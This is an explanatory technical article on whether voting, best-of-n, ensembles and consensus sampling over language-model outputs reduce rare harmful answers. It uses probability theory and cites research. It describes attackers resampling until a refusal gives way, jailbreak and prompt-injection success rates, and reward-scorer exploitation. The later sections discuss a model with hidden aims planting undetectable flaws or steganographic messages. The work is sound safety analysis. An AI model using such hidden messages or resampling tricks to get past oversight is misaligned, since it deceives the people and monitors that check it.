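# Does combining several AI outputs reduce rare harmful answers or only hide them?

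## Samples, aggregation rules and rare harm

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, usually choosing each piece partly at random. The same question therefore tends to produce differently worded answers, which occasionally differ in substance. A model may refuse to draft a scam email a thousand times and write it on the next try. Developers often draw several answers to one query and combine them, because the combined answer is more often correct on tasks such as mathematics. It is less obvious whether this also makes a system safer, since the average answer can improve while the rare harmful one stays just as likely.

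### Why one query gets many answers

Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. *SecInfer* (2025), a paper on defending models against planted instructions, defines a token's probability as the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. A decoding strategy then picks one token, the model appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer ends.

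Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. The software divides every logit by a setting called temperature before computing those probabilities. Temperatures below 1 favour the most likely tokens even more, while temperatures above 1 give unlikely tokens a better chance.

Suppose a model's answer to a harmful request can start with only two tokens, one that begins a refusal (99% at temperature 1) and one that begins to comply (1%). Temperature 2 takes the square root of the 99-to-1 odds, which gives about 10 to 1, so the compliant opening comes up 9% of the time. Temperature 0.5 squares the odds to 9,801 to 1, which leaves about 0.01%. Under greedy decoding the compliant opening never appears. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, and one that starts by complying can still turn into a refusal, but the example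 shows why the chance of harm depends on both the model and its sampling settings. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that, on prompts the models refuse under greedy decoding, 43% of samples at temperature 2 departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer began with a recognisable refusal, and the others refused in different words.

A model often gives different answers to the same query even at temperature 0, which in theory amounts to greedy decoding and gives one fixed answer. For Thinking Machines' September 2025 engineering study, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers asked one of Alibaba's Qwen models to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York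 City". The responses differed because server load affects how many requests are processed together in a batch. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. When the researchers fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were identical.

Many current models do not let the user choose greedy decoding. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists 33 of 205 models as lacking temperature control, including models in OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Claude Opus 4.7 onward. A user who queries such a model gets a sample, which is one complete answer drawn at random from the model for a given query.

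### The chance of harm

For a given query x, model, settings and test for harm, the per-query harm probability, p(x), is the chance that one sampled answer is harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call this query-risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it elicitation probability when the behaviour is a harmful one. The test for harm is usually another program. Angell and colleagues use a language model trained to grade answers on a five-point scale from 0 to 1, and they count scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A stricter grader would give a different p(x) for the same model.

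A single answer tells us very little about p(x). *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against testing models with greedy decoding alone, describes a prompt whose greedy answer was harmless but several sampled answers were harmful. It suggests that p(x) may be between 1% and 10% for some prompts of this kind. At 5%, ten samples contain at least one harmful answer 40% of the time, but a greedy test records zero risk.

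*Refusal-Gated Decoding* points to a smaller effect. For prompts that a model answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, without refusing, 0.72% to 1.40% of samples at temperature 2 were harmful, depending on the model. Most products use a lower temperature. The paper describes these rates as a low risk, which is reasonable for a comparison of decoding methods, but one harmful answer in a hundred would be a very high rate for a service that handles millions of queries.

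The deployment harm rate is the average of p(x) over the queries a system receives in use. It combines the distribution of inputs with the distribution of outputs for each input, which Angell and colleagues treat separately. Two services can therefore have the same deployment harm rate of one in a million but differ in whether asking again helps. If every query carries a one-in-a-million risk, asking again after a harmful answer will almost certainly produce a harmless one. If a single query in a million produces harm every time and the rest never do, repeating that query will produce harm again, however many samples the developer draws.

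Researchers use "the tail" to mean either the rare harmful samples of a query or the few queries with a high p(x). Real traffic presumably contains some of each. Jones and colleagues find that risk is often concentrated in the queries with the largest elicitation probabilities, so real systems partly resemble the second service.

### Rules for combining samples

Aggregation is any rule that turns several samples into one delivered answer or one reported score.

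Majority voting returns the answer that most samples or models give. It suits answers that a program can compare directly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two essays almost never match word for word, so to vote on free text, a developer must first sort the samples into groups, such as refusals and compliant answers. Errors in this sorting can change the result of the vote.

Best-of-n draws n samples and returns the one that a scorer ranks highest. *Saffron-1* (2025), a paper on using extra computation for safety, treats this kind of selection as the basic form of "inference scaling". The scorer is often a reward model, which is trained to score the quality of answers. The result depends heavily on what the score measures. A scorer that rewards helpfulness may well rank detailed harmful instructions above a polite refusal.

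An ensemble combines the answers or judgements of several different models. This can reduce harm because when one model fails on a query, another may handle it safely. The co-failure rate is the share of queries on which every model fails, leaving the ensemble with no safe answer to use.

Abstention means returning no answer when no candidate is acceptable. A developer can add it to any of the other rules, for example by requiring that eight of ten samples agree or that the best candidate reach a minimum score. With abstention, the harm rate depends on whether it is counted per query or per answer. A system that returns no answer to a random half of its queries halves the harm per query received, but the answers it returns are as risky as before.

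Some commercial products already use parallel computation to produce a single answer. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run in a setting that does this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats the standard model's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and OpenAI tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could materially change the risk. This approach relies on an assumption about how much the extra computation changes the chance of harm, which is the question here. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes a "pro mode" that applies more model work to a request and returns a single final answer, but it does not specify whether that work includes a vote, a scorer or something else.

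### Developer, evaluator, attacker

Suppose a model answers one query ten times, refusing nine times and giving usable instructions for a crime once. A developer who takes a majority vote delivers a refusal, but an attacker who sees all ten samples keeps the instructions. An evaluator scoring the model can report the same samples as 10% harmful (the average) or as safe (the majority verdict). The evaluator can also report the any-of-k rate, which is the share of queries with at least one harmful answer in k samples. This query counts as a failure on that measure.

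Drawing more samples widens the gap between these results. If p(x) is 10%, a vote over more samples makes a refusal more likely. But the attacker's chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − p(x))^n, which is 65% with ten samples and more than 99% with fifty. When an attacker makes N attempts on each harmful request in a set, researchers call the any-of-k rate the attack success rate at N, or ASR@N.

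An attacker using a product sees only one aggregated answer per attempt, not the raw samples. The chance of getting a harmful answer over repeated attempts therefore depends on the harm probability of the aggregated answer, which may be lower or higher than p(x). An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately bypasses the developer's aggregation rule.

An evaluator's choice of aggregation rule can hide harm. If a product delivers one sample per query but the evaluator scores the majority of ten, the evaluator will report the 10% risk in the example as zero. Published safety results use different rules, sometimes within a single document. For jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a strict rule in its test with adaptive attackers, under which the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n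 attempts allowed.

The same card covers prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an AI agent will read. In OpenAI's own test, which averages the results per query, the model scored 99.79% for robustness. In a different test, the security company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that 8.5% of them succeed at least once within 15 attempts.

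The counting rule explains only part of that gap. With an average failure rate of 0.21% per attempt, 15 attempts can succeed at least once in at most 15 × 0.21%, or 3.15%, of cases. So the Gray Swan attacks must also have been more effective per attempt.

### One in a million, many times a day

A small p(x) matters more when a model receives more queries. Angell and colleagues consider a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The model would give one harmful answer a day on average, but the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. Jones and colleagues call this chance aggregate risk and compute it by multiplying together the chances that each query goes well and subtracting the product from one, which here gives 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000. About 37% of days would have no harmful answer, 37% would have exactly one,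 and 26% would have two or more. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat the chance of at least one harmful answer and the average count as roughly equal, which holds only when the average count is well below one.

Large services handle far more than a million queries. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025, according to an OpenAI figure reported by TechRound. The number is probably higher now, given BNN Bloomberg's report a year later, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If one answer in a million were harmful, which is an illustrative rate and not a measured one, 2.5 billion prompts would yield 2,500 harmful answers a day. Reducing that to one a day would require a rate of one in 2.5 billion.

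Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries. A test with a thousand queries and one sample for each has a 0.1% chance of catching a one-in-a-million failure. A developer who runs such a test before and after adding a voting rule will almost certainly see no harmful answers either time, whether the rule cut the true rate tenfold or left it unchanged.

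### The question

Let p_A(x) be the chance that the answer delivered for query x under an aggregation rule A is harmful. With a single sample and no rule, this chance is p(x). Aggregation lowers the deployment harm rate if the average of p_A(x) over the queries a system receives in use is smaller than the average of p(x). A rule can lower the average and still make some queries more dangerous, so we also need to know for which queries the chance of harm falls, stays the same or rises. If a system can abstain, we also need to compare harm rates among delivered answers alone, because the system could otherwise appear safer only because it answers less often.

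Probability theory, selection experiments and studies of the errors that models share help show how far p_A(x) departs from p(x). Repeated-sampling tests, statistical estimates of rare events and data from deployed systems help show how large p(x) is and how it varies between queries, and therefore how much harm any rule could remove.

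## What probability theory says about voting and best-of-n

For a given query, each sample is an independent draw with the same chance p(x) of being harmful, because the model starts afresh each time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) tested a version of this for correct answers. It compared five sessions of 256 samples each on 500 maths problems and found that a problem's success rate varied little more between sessions than sampling noise would explain. The effect of a voting or selection rule on one query can therefore be calculated. Its effect on the deployment harm rate also depends on how p(x) varies across queries, which matters more than the number of samples.

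### How a majority vote changes the chance of harm

Suppose a program sorts every answer correctly as harmful or harmless, and the developer delivers an answer from the larger group. Write p for p(x) while the query stays the same. With five samples, harm wins if three, four or five of them are harmful. Any particular set of three harmful and two harmless samples has probability p^3(1 − p)^2, and there are ten such sets. Adding the other two possibilities gives

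10p^3(1 − p)^2 + 5p^4(1 − p) + p^5.

For any odd n, the same reasoning gives the probability of a majority error as the sum of C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j) over every j from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples out of n. When p is small, the first term dominates, so the error probability is roughly 3p^2 for a vote of three and 10p^3 for a vote of five. This is why voting looks powerful against rare errors.

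More votes do not always help. Take a vote with 2k + 1 samples and draw two more. The result changes only if the vote was as close as possible and both new samples go to the losing side. A narrow harmless win becomes a harmful one with probability C(2k + 1, k) p^k (1 − p)^(k+1) × p^2. A narrow harmful win becomes harmless with probability C(2k + 1, k) p^(k+1) (1 − p)^k × (1 − p)^2. Subtracting the second from the first gives the change in the chance of harm:

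C(2k + 1, k) × [p(1 − p)]^(k+1) × (2p − 1).

Every factor before the last bracket is positive, so the two extra samples lower the chance of harm if p is below one half and raise it if p is above one half. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same reversal for juries in 1785.

| Chance that one sample is harmful | Vote of 5 delivers harm | Vote of 25 delivers harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001% | effectively 0 |
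| 10% | 0.86% | 0.00002% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 15.4% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 84.6% |
| 90% | 99.1% | over 99.9999% |

A vote of five can lower a deployment harm rate, leave it unchanged or raise it, as three hypothetical services show. In the first, every query has p = 0.001, and the vote cuts the rate from one in a thousand to about one in 100 million. In the second, 0.1% of queries produce harm every time and the rest never do, so all five samples agree on every query and the rate stays at one in a thousand. In the third, 0.2% of queries have p = 0.6 and the rest are safe. The vote raises the rate from 0.12% with a single sample to about 0.137%, and larger votes bring it closer to 0.2%, the share of risky queries. In general, as n grows, the harm rate under voting approaches the share of queries with p(x) above one half, plus half the share at exactly one half.

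The figure of one in 100 million may be too low, because it assumes that no query is much riskier than average and that the sorting program makes almost no mistakes. If the program mislabelled a batch of answers and let harm through on one query in a million, that fault alone would cause a hundred times as much harm as the formula predicts.

Requiring unanimity, with abstention otherwise, has a less obvious effect. On a query with p = 0.6, five samples are all harmful 7.8% of the time and all harmless 1.0% of the time, so the system returns nothing in the other 91% of cases. Harm per query received falls from 60% to 7.8%. Of the answers that the system does deliver, though, 88% are harmful. (Agreement among several different models is another matter, and can support a guarantee if enough of the models are safe.)

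Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often a vote makes individual queries worse, judging answers by correctness rather than harm. Two small models each answered 198 graduate-level science questions, with about 64 samples per question. Compared with a single sample, the 64-sample vote lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. On the worst-hit question, accuracy fell by 47 percentage points. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because a few questions gained a lot. These are hard questions for weak models, so the proportions are probably a poor guide to harm in a well-trained product, but they show that a vote can improve the average while making most queries worse.

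### The Eckhardt–Lee identity

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. They proposed making flight-control software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking the majority output. If each version failed on one input in a thousand, two versions would both fail on one in a million only if their failures were statistically independent.

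Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this generally does not follow, even if the teams work independently. For each input, they consider what proportion of all the programs that might have been written would fail on it. If we replace "program" with "sample" and "fail" with "give a harmful answer", that proportion is p(x), and their mathematics applies unchanged.

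For a given query, two samples are both harmful with probability p(x)^2. Over all the traffic, the chance is the average of p(x)^2. Since a variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average,

chance that both are harmful = (average of p(x))^2 + variance of p(x).

The first term is the value expected under independence. The second is zero only if p(x) is the same for practically every query. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. Neither coin affects the other, but both are tossed under the same condition, just as two samples are drawn for the same query.

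If one sample is harmful, the chance that a second sample for the same query is also harmful equals the average of p(x) plus the ratio of its variance to that average. This follows from dividing the chance that both samples are harmful by the average, and *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) also states it. For the three services above, this chance is 0.1%, 100% and 60%.

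Variance in difficulty across queries can make voting less effective even when no query defeats most versions. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's numerical examples, about 99% of inputs never cause a failure, no input defeats more than 10% of versions, and the average failure rate is 0.02%. A majority vote among five versions reduces failures about a hundredfold, whereas the independence formula predicts a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. Engineers would need 17 versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five according to the formula.

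Eckhardt and Lee also construct a case like the third service, in which 60% of versions fail on a subset of inputs, and they call it "perhaps highly unlikely". That seems fair for flight software, but it is less reassuring for a language model open to the public, because people who write jailbreaks look for exactly those queries. If a jailbreak works on a single output more than half the time, voting makes it succeed more often.

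A developer cannot tell from the variance alone whether voting will help. Suppose a fourth service always produces harm on 0.04% of queries and has p = 0.4 on another 0.2%. Its p(x) has the same average as the third service's, 0.12%, and the same variance. A vote of five raises the third service's harm rate to 0.137% but lowers the fourth's to 0.103%. As the number of votes grows, the rates approach 0.2% and 0.04%, respectively. The results differ because more of the third service's risk comes from queries with p(x) above one half. Eckhardt and Lee prove that voting cannot do worse than a single version, on average, if no input has a failure proportion above one half. More generally, the same is true if every range of proportions above one half contains no more inputs than the corresponding range an equal distance below one half.

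In practice, the spread is very large for correct answers to maths problems. Bay and Yearick divide the variance by its largest possible value for a given average, which gives a correlation between 0 and 1. They find values of 0.41 to 0.61 for two Llama 3 models on two benchmarks, compared with 0, 1 and 0.6 for the three services. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that one of these models solves competition problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them at least once, but the measured figure is 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The spread may be different for harmful answers, so developers have to measure it on their own traffic.

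With two different models, the covariance between their harm probabilities replaces the variance. Popov and Littlewood point out that covariance, unlike variance, can be negative. Two models with different weak spots could then fail together even less often than independence predicts.

### Votes on free text

All of this assumes that a program can tell which answers count as the same. Equivalent free-text answers rarely match word for word, so one substitute is to show all the candidates to a language model and ask which is most consistent with the rest. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, instead convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, group nearby answers, and choose the one closest to the centre of the largest group. Compared with picking an answer at random, this raised accuracy by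 up to 17 percentage points in maths and up to 4 in coding. Asking a model to choose sometimes gave worse results with more candidates.

The result of a vote can depend on how the program groups the answers. Suppose 40% of samples give usable instructions for a crime, 30% refuse and 30% offer safe general information. A vote over many samples will almost always select the instructions if the program counts the three groups separately, but a safe answer if it merges the two safe groups. Counting groups separately can also favor safe answers. If 60% of samples are harmful but split evenly among six different methods, each method gets 10% and loses to a 40% block of refusals. The one-half boundary in the previous calculations applies only when there are two groups.

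Voting works in maths in large part because wrong answers are scattered. On the 500 problems mentioned earlier, Bay and Yearick found that the model was right more than half the time on only 20%, but the right answer was the most common one on 45%. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, finds that reasoning models lose some of this advantage. Althoubi tested each of two Qwen models with and without a written chain of reasoning on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the smaller model on one maths benchmark, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in overall accuracy. Whether harmful answers cluster in the same way is an open question, but it would be unwise to assume that they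 scatter.

Voting on free text has a further weakness specific to rare harm, because it compares the gist of the answers and then delivers one of them whole. Suppose a hundred answers to a medical question all recommend the same drug, but one gives a dangerous dose. A program that groups answers by general meaning puts all hundred together. If the dose doesn't affect which answer the program picks, it delivers the dangerous one 1% of the time, the same rate as without a vote.

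### The range of best-of-n

A program that can recognise harm is better used to select a harmless answer than to take a majority vote. If each answer is harmful with probability p = 0.6, five independent samples include at least one harmless answer 92% of the time, but a majority vote returns a harmful one 68% of the time. Best-of-n can select a harmless answer even when most are harmful, if its scorer can recognise harm.

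If each of n samples is independently harmful with probability p, any rule that must deliver one of them delivers a harmful one with probability between p^n and 1 − (1 − p)^n. The rule has no harmless option when all n samples are harmful, which happens with probability p^n. It can deliver harm only if at least one sample is harmful, which gives the upper limit.

A scorer that detects harm perfectly and always ranks a harmless answer above a harmful one reaches the lower limit, p^n. If the system may also abstain or send a stock refusal when every sample is harmful, the chance of harm drops to zero, and p^n becomes the chance that the user gets no real answer. A scorer that ranks answers by some other quality, such as length or politeness, leaves the chance of harm at p if that quality is unrelated to harm on this query, because the chosen answer is then as likely to be harmful as any other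 sample. A scorer that always ranks harmful answers above harmless ones, perhaps because it rewards detailed compliance, picks a harmful answer whenever there is one, which gives the upper limit. This limit never exceeds np, since the chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their chances. With p = 0.001 and n = 16, the upper limit is 1.6%.

For the first three invented services, five samples per query would give the following numbers of harmful answers per million queries, on average:

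| Rule | Every query at p = 0.001 | 0.1% of queries at p = 1 | 0.2% of queries at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Majority vote | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,365 |
| Best-of-5, perfect detector, no abstention | effectively 0 | 1,000 | 156 |
| Best-of-5, scorer blind to harm | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Best-of-5, scorer prefers harm | 4,990 | 1,000 | 1,980 |

In the second service, choosing among samples makes no difference because none of them is ever safe. Only abstaining or using a safe answer from elsewhere can help. In the other two services, the scorer matters far more than the number of samples. Where a real reward model falls in this range has to be measured, and the result may differ between a request for a poem and a request for a weapon.

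### A detector that misses some harm

Real detectors catch some harmful answers but not all. Suppose p = 0.001 for every query, and a detector rejects 95% of harmful answers and no harmless ones. The system draws 16 samples, discards those the detector rejects, and delivers one of the rest at random.

Iyengar derives an exact formula for this kind of selection. He writes it for correct answers, but it works equally well for harmful ones. Let s be the chance that a sample passes the detector and b the chance that it is both harmful and passes. The system then delivers a harmful answer with probability

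(b/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

The first factor is the share of harmful answers among those that pass, and the second is the chance that at least one sample passes. Here b is 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005 and s is almost 1, so the product is about 0.00005 whether n is 1, 16 or 1,000. The detector alone reduces the harm rate twentyfold. The extra samples only prevent an abstention on about one query in a thousand.

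That floor depends on the risk being spread evenly. The second service has the same average risk, but 0.1% of its queries always produce harmful answers. If the detector misses 5% of harmful answers at random, at least one gets past it on 5% of these queries with one sample and on 56% with 16 samples (1 − 0.95^16). The system then delivers a harmful answer because it has no harmless ones to choose from. The deployment harm rate rises from 0.00005 with one sample to 0.00056 with 16. Retrying until an answer passes therefore undoes more than half of the detector's harm reduction, on the queries where a refusal would have been best.

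*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found a similar effect in code generation. Models resubmitted programs until one passed a set of unit tests, and more thorough tests then showed which of the passing programs were wrong. Resampling cannot lower the chance that a wrong program passes, and problems that need many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where wrong programs are common. When such mistakes carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computation. For a weak model, the best number can be zero if the penalty for a mistake exceeds the reward for a success. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) found that when best-of-n uses an acceptance threshold, the chance of wrongly accepting a bad answer to a difficult prompt rises with the number of samples.

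The calculations so far assume that the system picks at random among the answers that pass. Best-of-n picks the one with the highest score, and the harmful answers that the detector misses may also score highest. If they always do, the 16-sample system with evenly spread risk delivers harm whenever at least one sample is an undetected harmful answer. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − 0.00005)^16, or about 0.0008, so most of the twentyfold reduction is lost. The rate returns to the original 0.001 at about 20 samples and reaches about 0.005 at 100 samples, five times the rate with no safeguard.

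*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares choosing the top-scoring output to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. The more candidates a system compares, the more likely it is that the winner was chosen because of a scoring error. The paper describes cases where true quality improves steadily with n, cases where it rises and then falls, and cases where it falls from the start. A test that finds less harm with four samples therefore doesn't show that there will be less harm with 64. Iyengar's formula for top-score selection shows that, as n grows, the outcome depends on how accurate the scorer is at the very top of its range, and a developer can learn little about that from average accuracy.

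Adding more detectors helps only if they miss different harmful answers. If each check of a harmful answer has an independent 5% chance of missing it, a majority of three checks misses only 0.7%. If the detector always misses the same 5% of harmful answers, three checks still miss 5%. The Eckhardt–Lee problem therefore applies to detectors as well as models. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on one maths benchmark fool at least six of eight language-model judges. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports the same problem with repeated calls to a single judge. On about 80% of the criteria, the judge was right more often than not, and voting soon brought its accuracy close to 100%. On the remaining 20%, more votes made the wrong verdict more likely.

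### Worst-case results for answer quality

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a paper accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, proves how badly voting and best-of-n can do in the worst case. It covers task quality, such as getting a maths problem right, but not harm. It measures regret, the gap in quality between the best possible answer and the best answer the system submits. The system may submit up to k answers, so k = 1 for a product that delivers one answer.

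In some constructed cases, the regret of majority voting stays above a fixed amount however many samples the system draws. For example, if the right answer has a probability of 20% and two wrong answers have 40% each, a large vote will almost never return the right one. The result holds even when a perfectly accurate scorer weights the votes, provided that the right answer is rare enough.

Best-of-n can fail because it draws too few samples, which may not include the right answer, or so many that errors in the scorer determine which answer it picks. With too many samples, the worst-case regret is at least of the order of √(Nε²/k), up to a maximum of order 1, where N is the number of samples and ε² is the scorer's average squared error. The square root arises because a group of answers that turns up about once in N samples can have scores that are wrong by √(Nε²) and still add only ε² to the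 average squared error. With ε² = 0.0001, such a group's scores could be off by 0.1 at 100 samples and by 1, the whole scale, at 10,000.

Typical samples include few harmful answers, so a scorer tested on them can be completely wrong about the harmful ones and still do very well on average.

As a remedy, Di and colleagues propose discarding every answer that appears in less than a set fraction of the samples, then picking the best-scored of the rest. They prove that this achieves the best possible worst-case regret, up to constant factors, and that drawing more samples does not make it worse. In an experiment with up to 2,000 samples per competition maths problem, best-of-n tended to get worse as the number grew, while their method held steady and, using a threshold of 0.5%, beat both alternatives from 200 samples upwards. Applied to harmful answers, such a filter would usually remove one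 that appears once in a thousand samples before a faulty scorer could choose it. It would not remove one that appears 60% of the time, and on a query where nearly every sample is harmful, it might discard the rare refusal. With free text, somebody still has to decide which answers count as the same.

### When the candidates are agents

The calculations for best-of-n assume that a discarded sample does no harm. This is reasonable for a chatbot, because nobody reads the rejected drafts. But an agent, a model that can run commands or send messages, may do harm before the scorer rejects its attempt. If n agents all carry out a task, the chance that at least one of them does something harmful is 1 − (1 − p)^n, even if a perfect detector then chooses among the results. For p = 0.001 and 16 agents, this is 1.6%, the same as with a scorer that ranks harmful outputs highest.

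Engineers face this problem when they speed up agents by running a likely next action before checking that it is the right one. *SPECMEM* (2026) gives the examples of transferring funds and deleting a database table, where a check afterwards comes too late. It labels each tool in advance and holds back the irreversible ones until the check is complete. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) allows an early trial run only if the action changes nothing, repeating it leads to the same final state, or the system can hold back its effects until approval. Sending an email or charging a card as soon as the agent calls the tool meets none of these conditions.

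A developer can also give each candidate its own copy of the computer. In an experiment for *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), the system tried each proposed action in a separate virtual machine copied from the agent's current state. A judge then compared the outcomes, and none of the copies replaced the live machine. This protects the computer's files and programs, but an action can still change systems outside the copy. For example, *DeltaBox* (2026), a system for rolling agents back to an earlier state, cannot reverse a change to a remote database without help from the service that runs the database.

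The safest arrangement is for the agents to write out their proposed actions and for the system to execute only the winner. The limits for best-of-n then apply, but the scorer will probably miss more of the harmful actions because it has to judge each one before seeing what it does.

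## A guarantee from agreement among several models

Best-of-n depends on a scorer that detects harm, and some harmful answers may get past any scorer. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) propose a rule that compares the probabilities several models give to the same answer and abstains if too few of them would plausibly have written it. The rule does not try to detect harm. They prove a limit on the chance that it returns a harmful answer, which makes it the strongest theoretical case that aggregation can add safety.

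### Harms that inspection cannot find

Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend and hides something in its output. It might plant a security flaw in a program or encode a secret message in the wording of an ordinary text (steganography). They cite proofs that no general method can reliably find such flaws or messages by examining the output, no matter how capable the examiner is.

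A rule that picks the best-looking candidate can make this worse, because the only model with a brilliant answer may be the malicious one. Kalai and colleagues give the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted when it seemed the best-designed option. It turned out to contain a backdoor that the National Security Agency had planted.

However, a language model can compute the exact probability that it would have written a given answer, even another model's answer, by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the tokens. If a second model would have written the same answer about as often as the first, delivering it is about as safe as using the second model. An answer that the second model would almost never have written is suspicious.

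One method takes the median of these probabilities for each answer and delivers answers in proportion to it. If most of the models are safe, the median lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the safe models give, so a minority of unsafe models cannot raise a harmful answer's median above the highest probability a safe model gives it. But nobody knows an efficient way to sample from this median distribution. Its safety also depends on how much the safe models overlap, which a developer cannot measure without knowing which models are safe.

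### The algorithm

Consensus sampling avoids both problems. The developer chooses k models, a number s of them to assume safe, and a maximum number of rounds, R. For each query, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y. Let M(y) be the average of all k probabilities and L(y) the average of the s lowest.
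3. Deliver y with probability L(y)/M(y).
4. Otherwise, discard y and start again. After R failed rounds, abstain.

Suppose there are three models and s = 2. If they assign probabilities of 3%, 2% and 0.1% to an answer, the two lowest average 1.05% and all three average 1.7%. The algorithm therefore accepts the answer 62% of the time. If one model assigns a probability of 10% to a harmful answer and the other two each assign one in a billion, the algorithm accepts it about three times in 100 million.

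### The theorem and its proof

Kalai and colleagues prove that, on a given query, the probability of delivering a harmful answer is at most R times the average probability that the s safest models produce one.

The proof starts with a single round, which draws an answer y with probability M(y) and accepts it with probability L(y)/M(y), so it delivers y with probability L(y). The chance that the round delivers a harmful answer is therefore the sum of L(y) over all harmful answers. For each answer, the s lowest probabilities add up to no more than the probabilities from any particular s models, including the s that are safest on this query. One round is therefore no more likely to deliver a harmful answer than those s models are on average, and R rounds are at most R times as likely to do so as one round.

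The proven limit applies to any definition of harm, including one that nobody has thought of yet, no matter how the unsafe models behave.

Kalai and colleagues also show where the factor R comes from. The algorithm's output is distributed as if it drew R samples from the safe models and the unsafe models could influence only which of those samples it returned, if any. At worst, the unsafe models act like a best-of-n scorer that gives harmful answers the highest scores.

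The chance that a single round returns an answer is Z, the sum of L(y) over all possible answers. The rounds are independent, so the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. Z is 1 if all the models are identical. If s is 1, Z is 0 when no answer has a positive probability under all the models.

### A worked example

Suppose two of three models produce harm on a query one time in a million, while the third does so half the time. The developer does not know which is which and sets s = 2 and R = 10. Suppose also that Z = 0.3.

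Picking a model at random would produce a harmful answer one time in six. Under consensus sampling, the chance is at most 10 × 0.000001, or one in 100,000, about 17,000 times lower. The algorithm abstains with probability 0.7^10, or about 2.8%.

The true risk is lower still, because the algorithm usually stops before the tenth round. It runs 3.2 rounds on average, which limits the risk of harm to 3.2 in a million.

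Consensus sampling is useful when no program can recognise the harm. If one could, a majority vote with one answer from each model would be simpler and work even better. It would return a harmful answer only about once in a million queries, because at least one of the two safe models would have to fail.

### Safe models and shared flaws

The theorem compares the algorithm's risk with that of the safest models and does not guarantee that it will be lower. Consensus sampling is useful when a developer does not know which models are safe. In the example, a developer who did know could use one of the safe models alone, with a risk of one in a million and no abstentions.

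Consensus sampling can be safer than every model in the group if their flaws differ. The method was inspired by one in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023). That paper describes two models that each reproduce a different copyrighted text half the time and otherwise behave identically. A rule that keeps only the probability the two models share never reproduces either text.

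The theorem may offer no protection when models share a flaw. Suppose two of the three models are identical. They give the same harmful answer half the time and otherwise answer as the safe third model does. With s = 2, the theorem's limit is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, which is meaningless because it is above 1. In this case, the algorithm gives the harmful answer a third of the time, as often as picking a model at random would.

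Setting s = 1 would remove the harm in this case, because the safe model never gives the harmful answer. But it would also let a single hostile model make the algorithm abstain on every query by assigning zero probability to everything the others might write.

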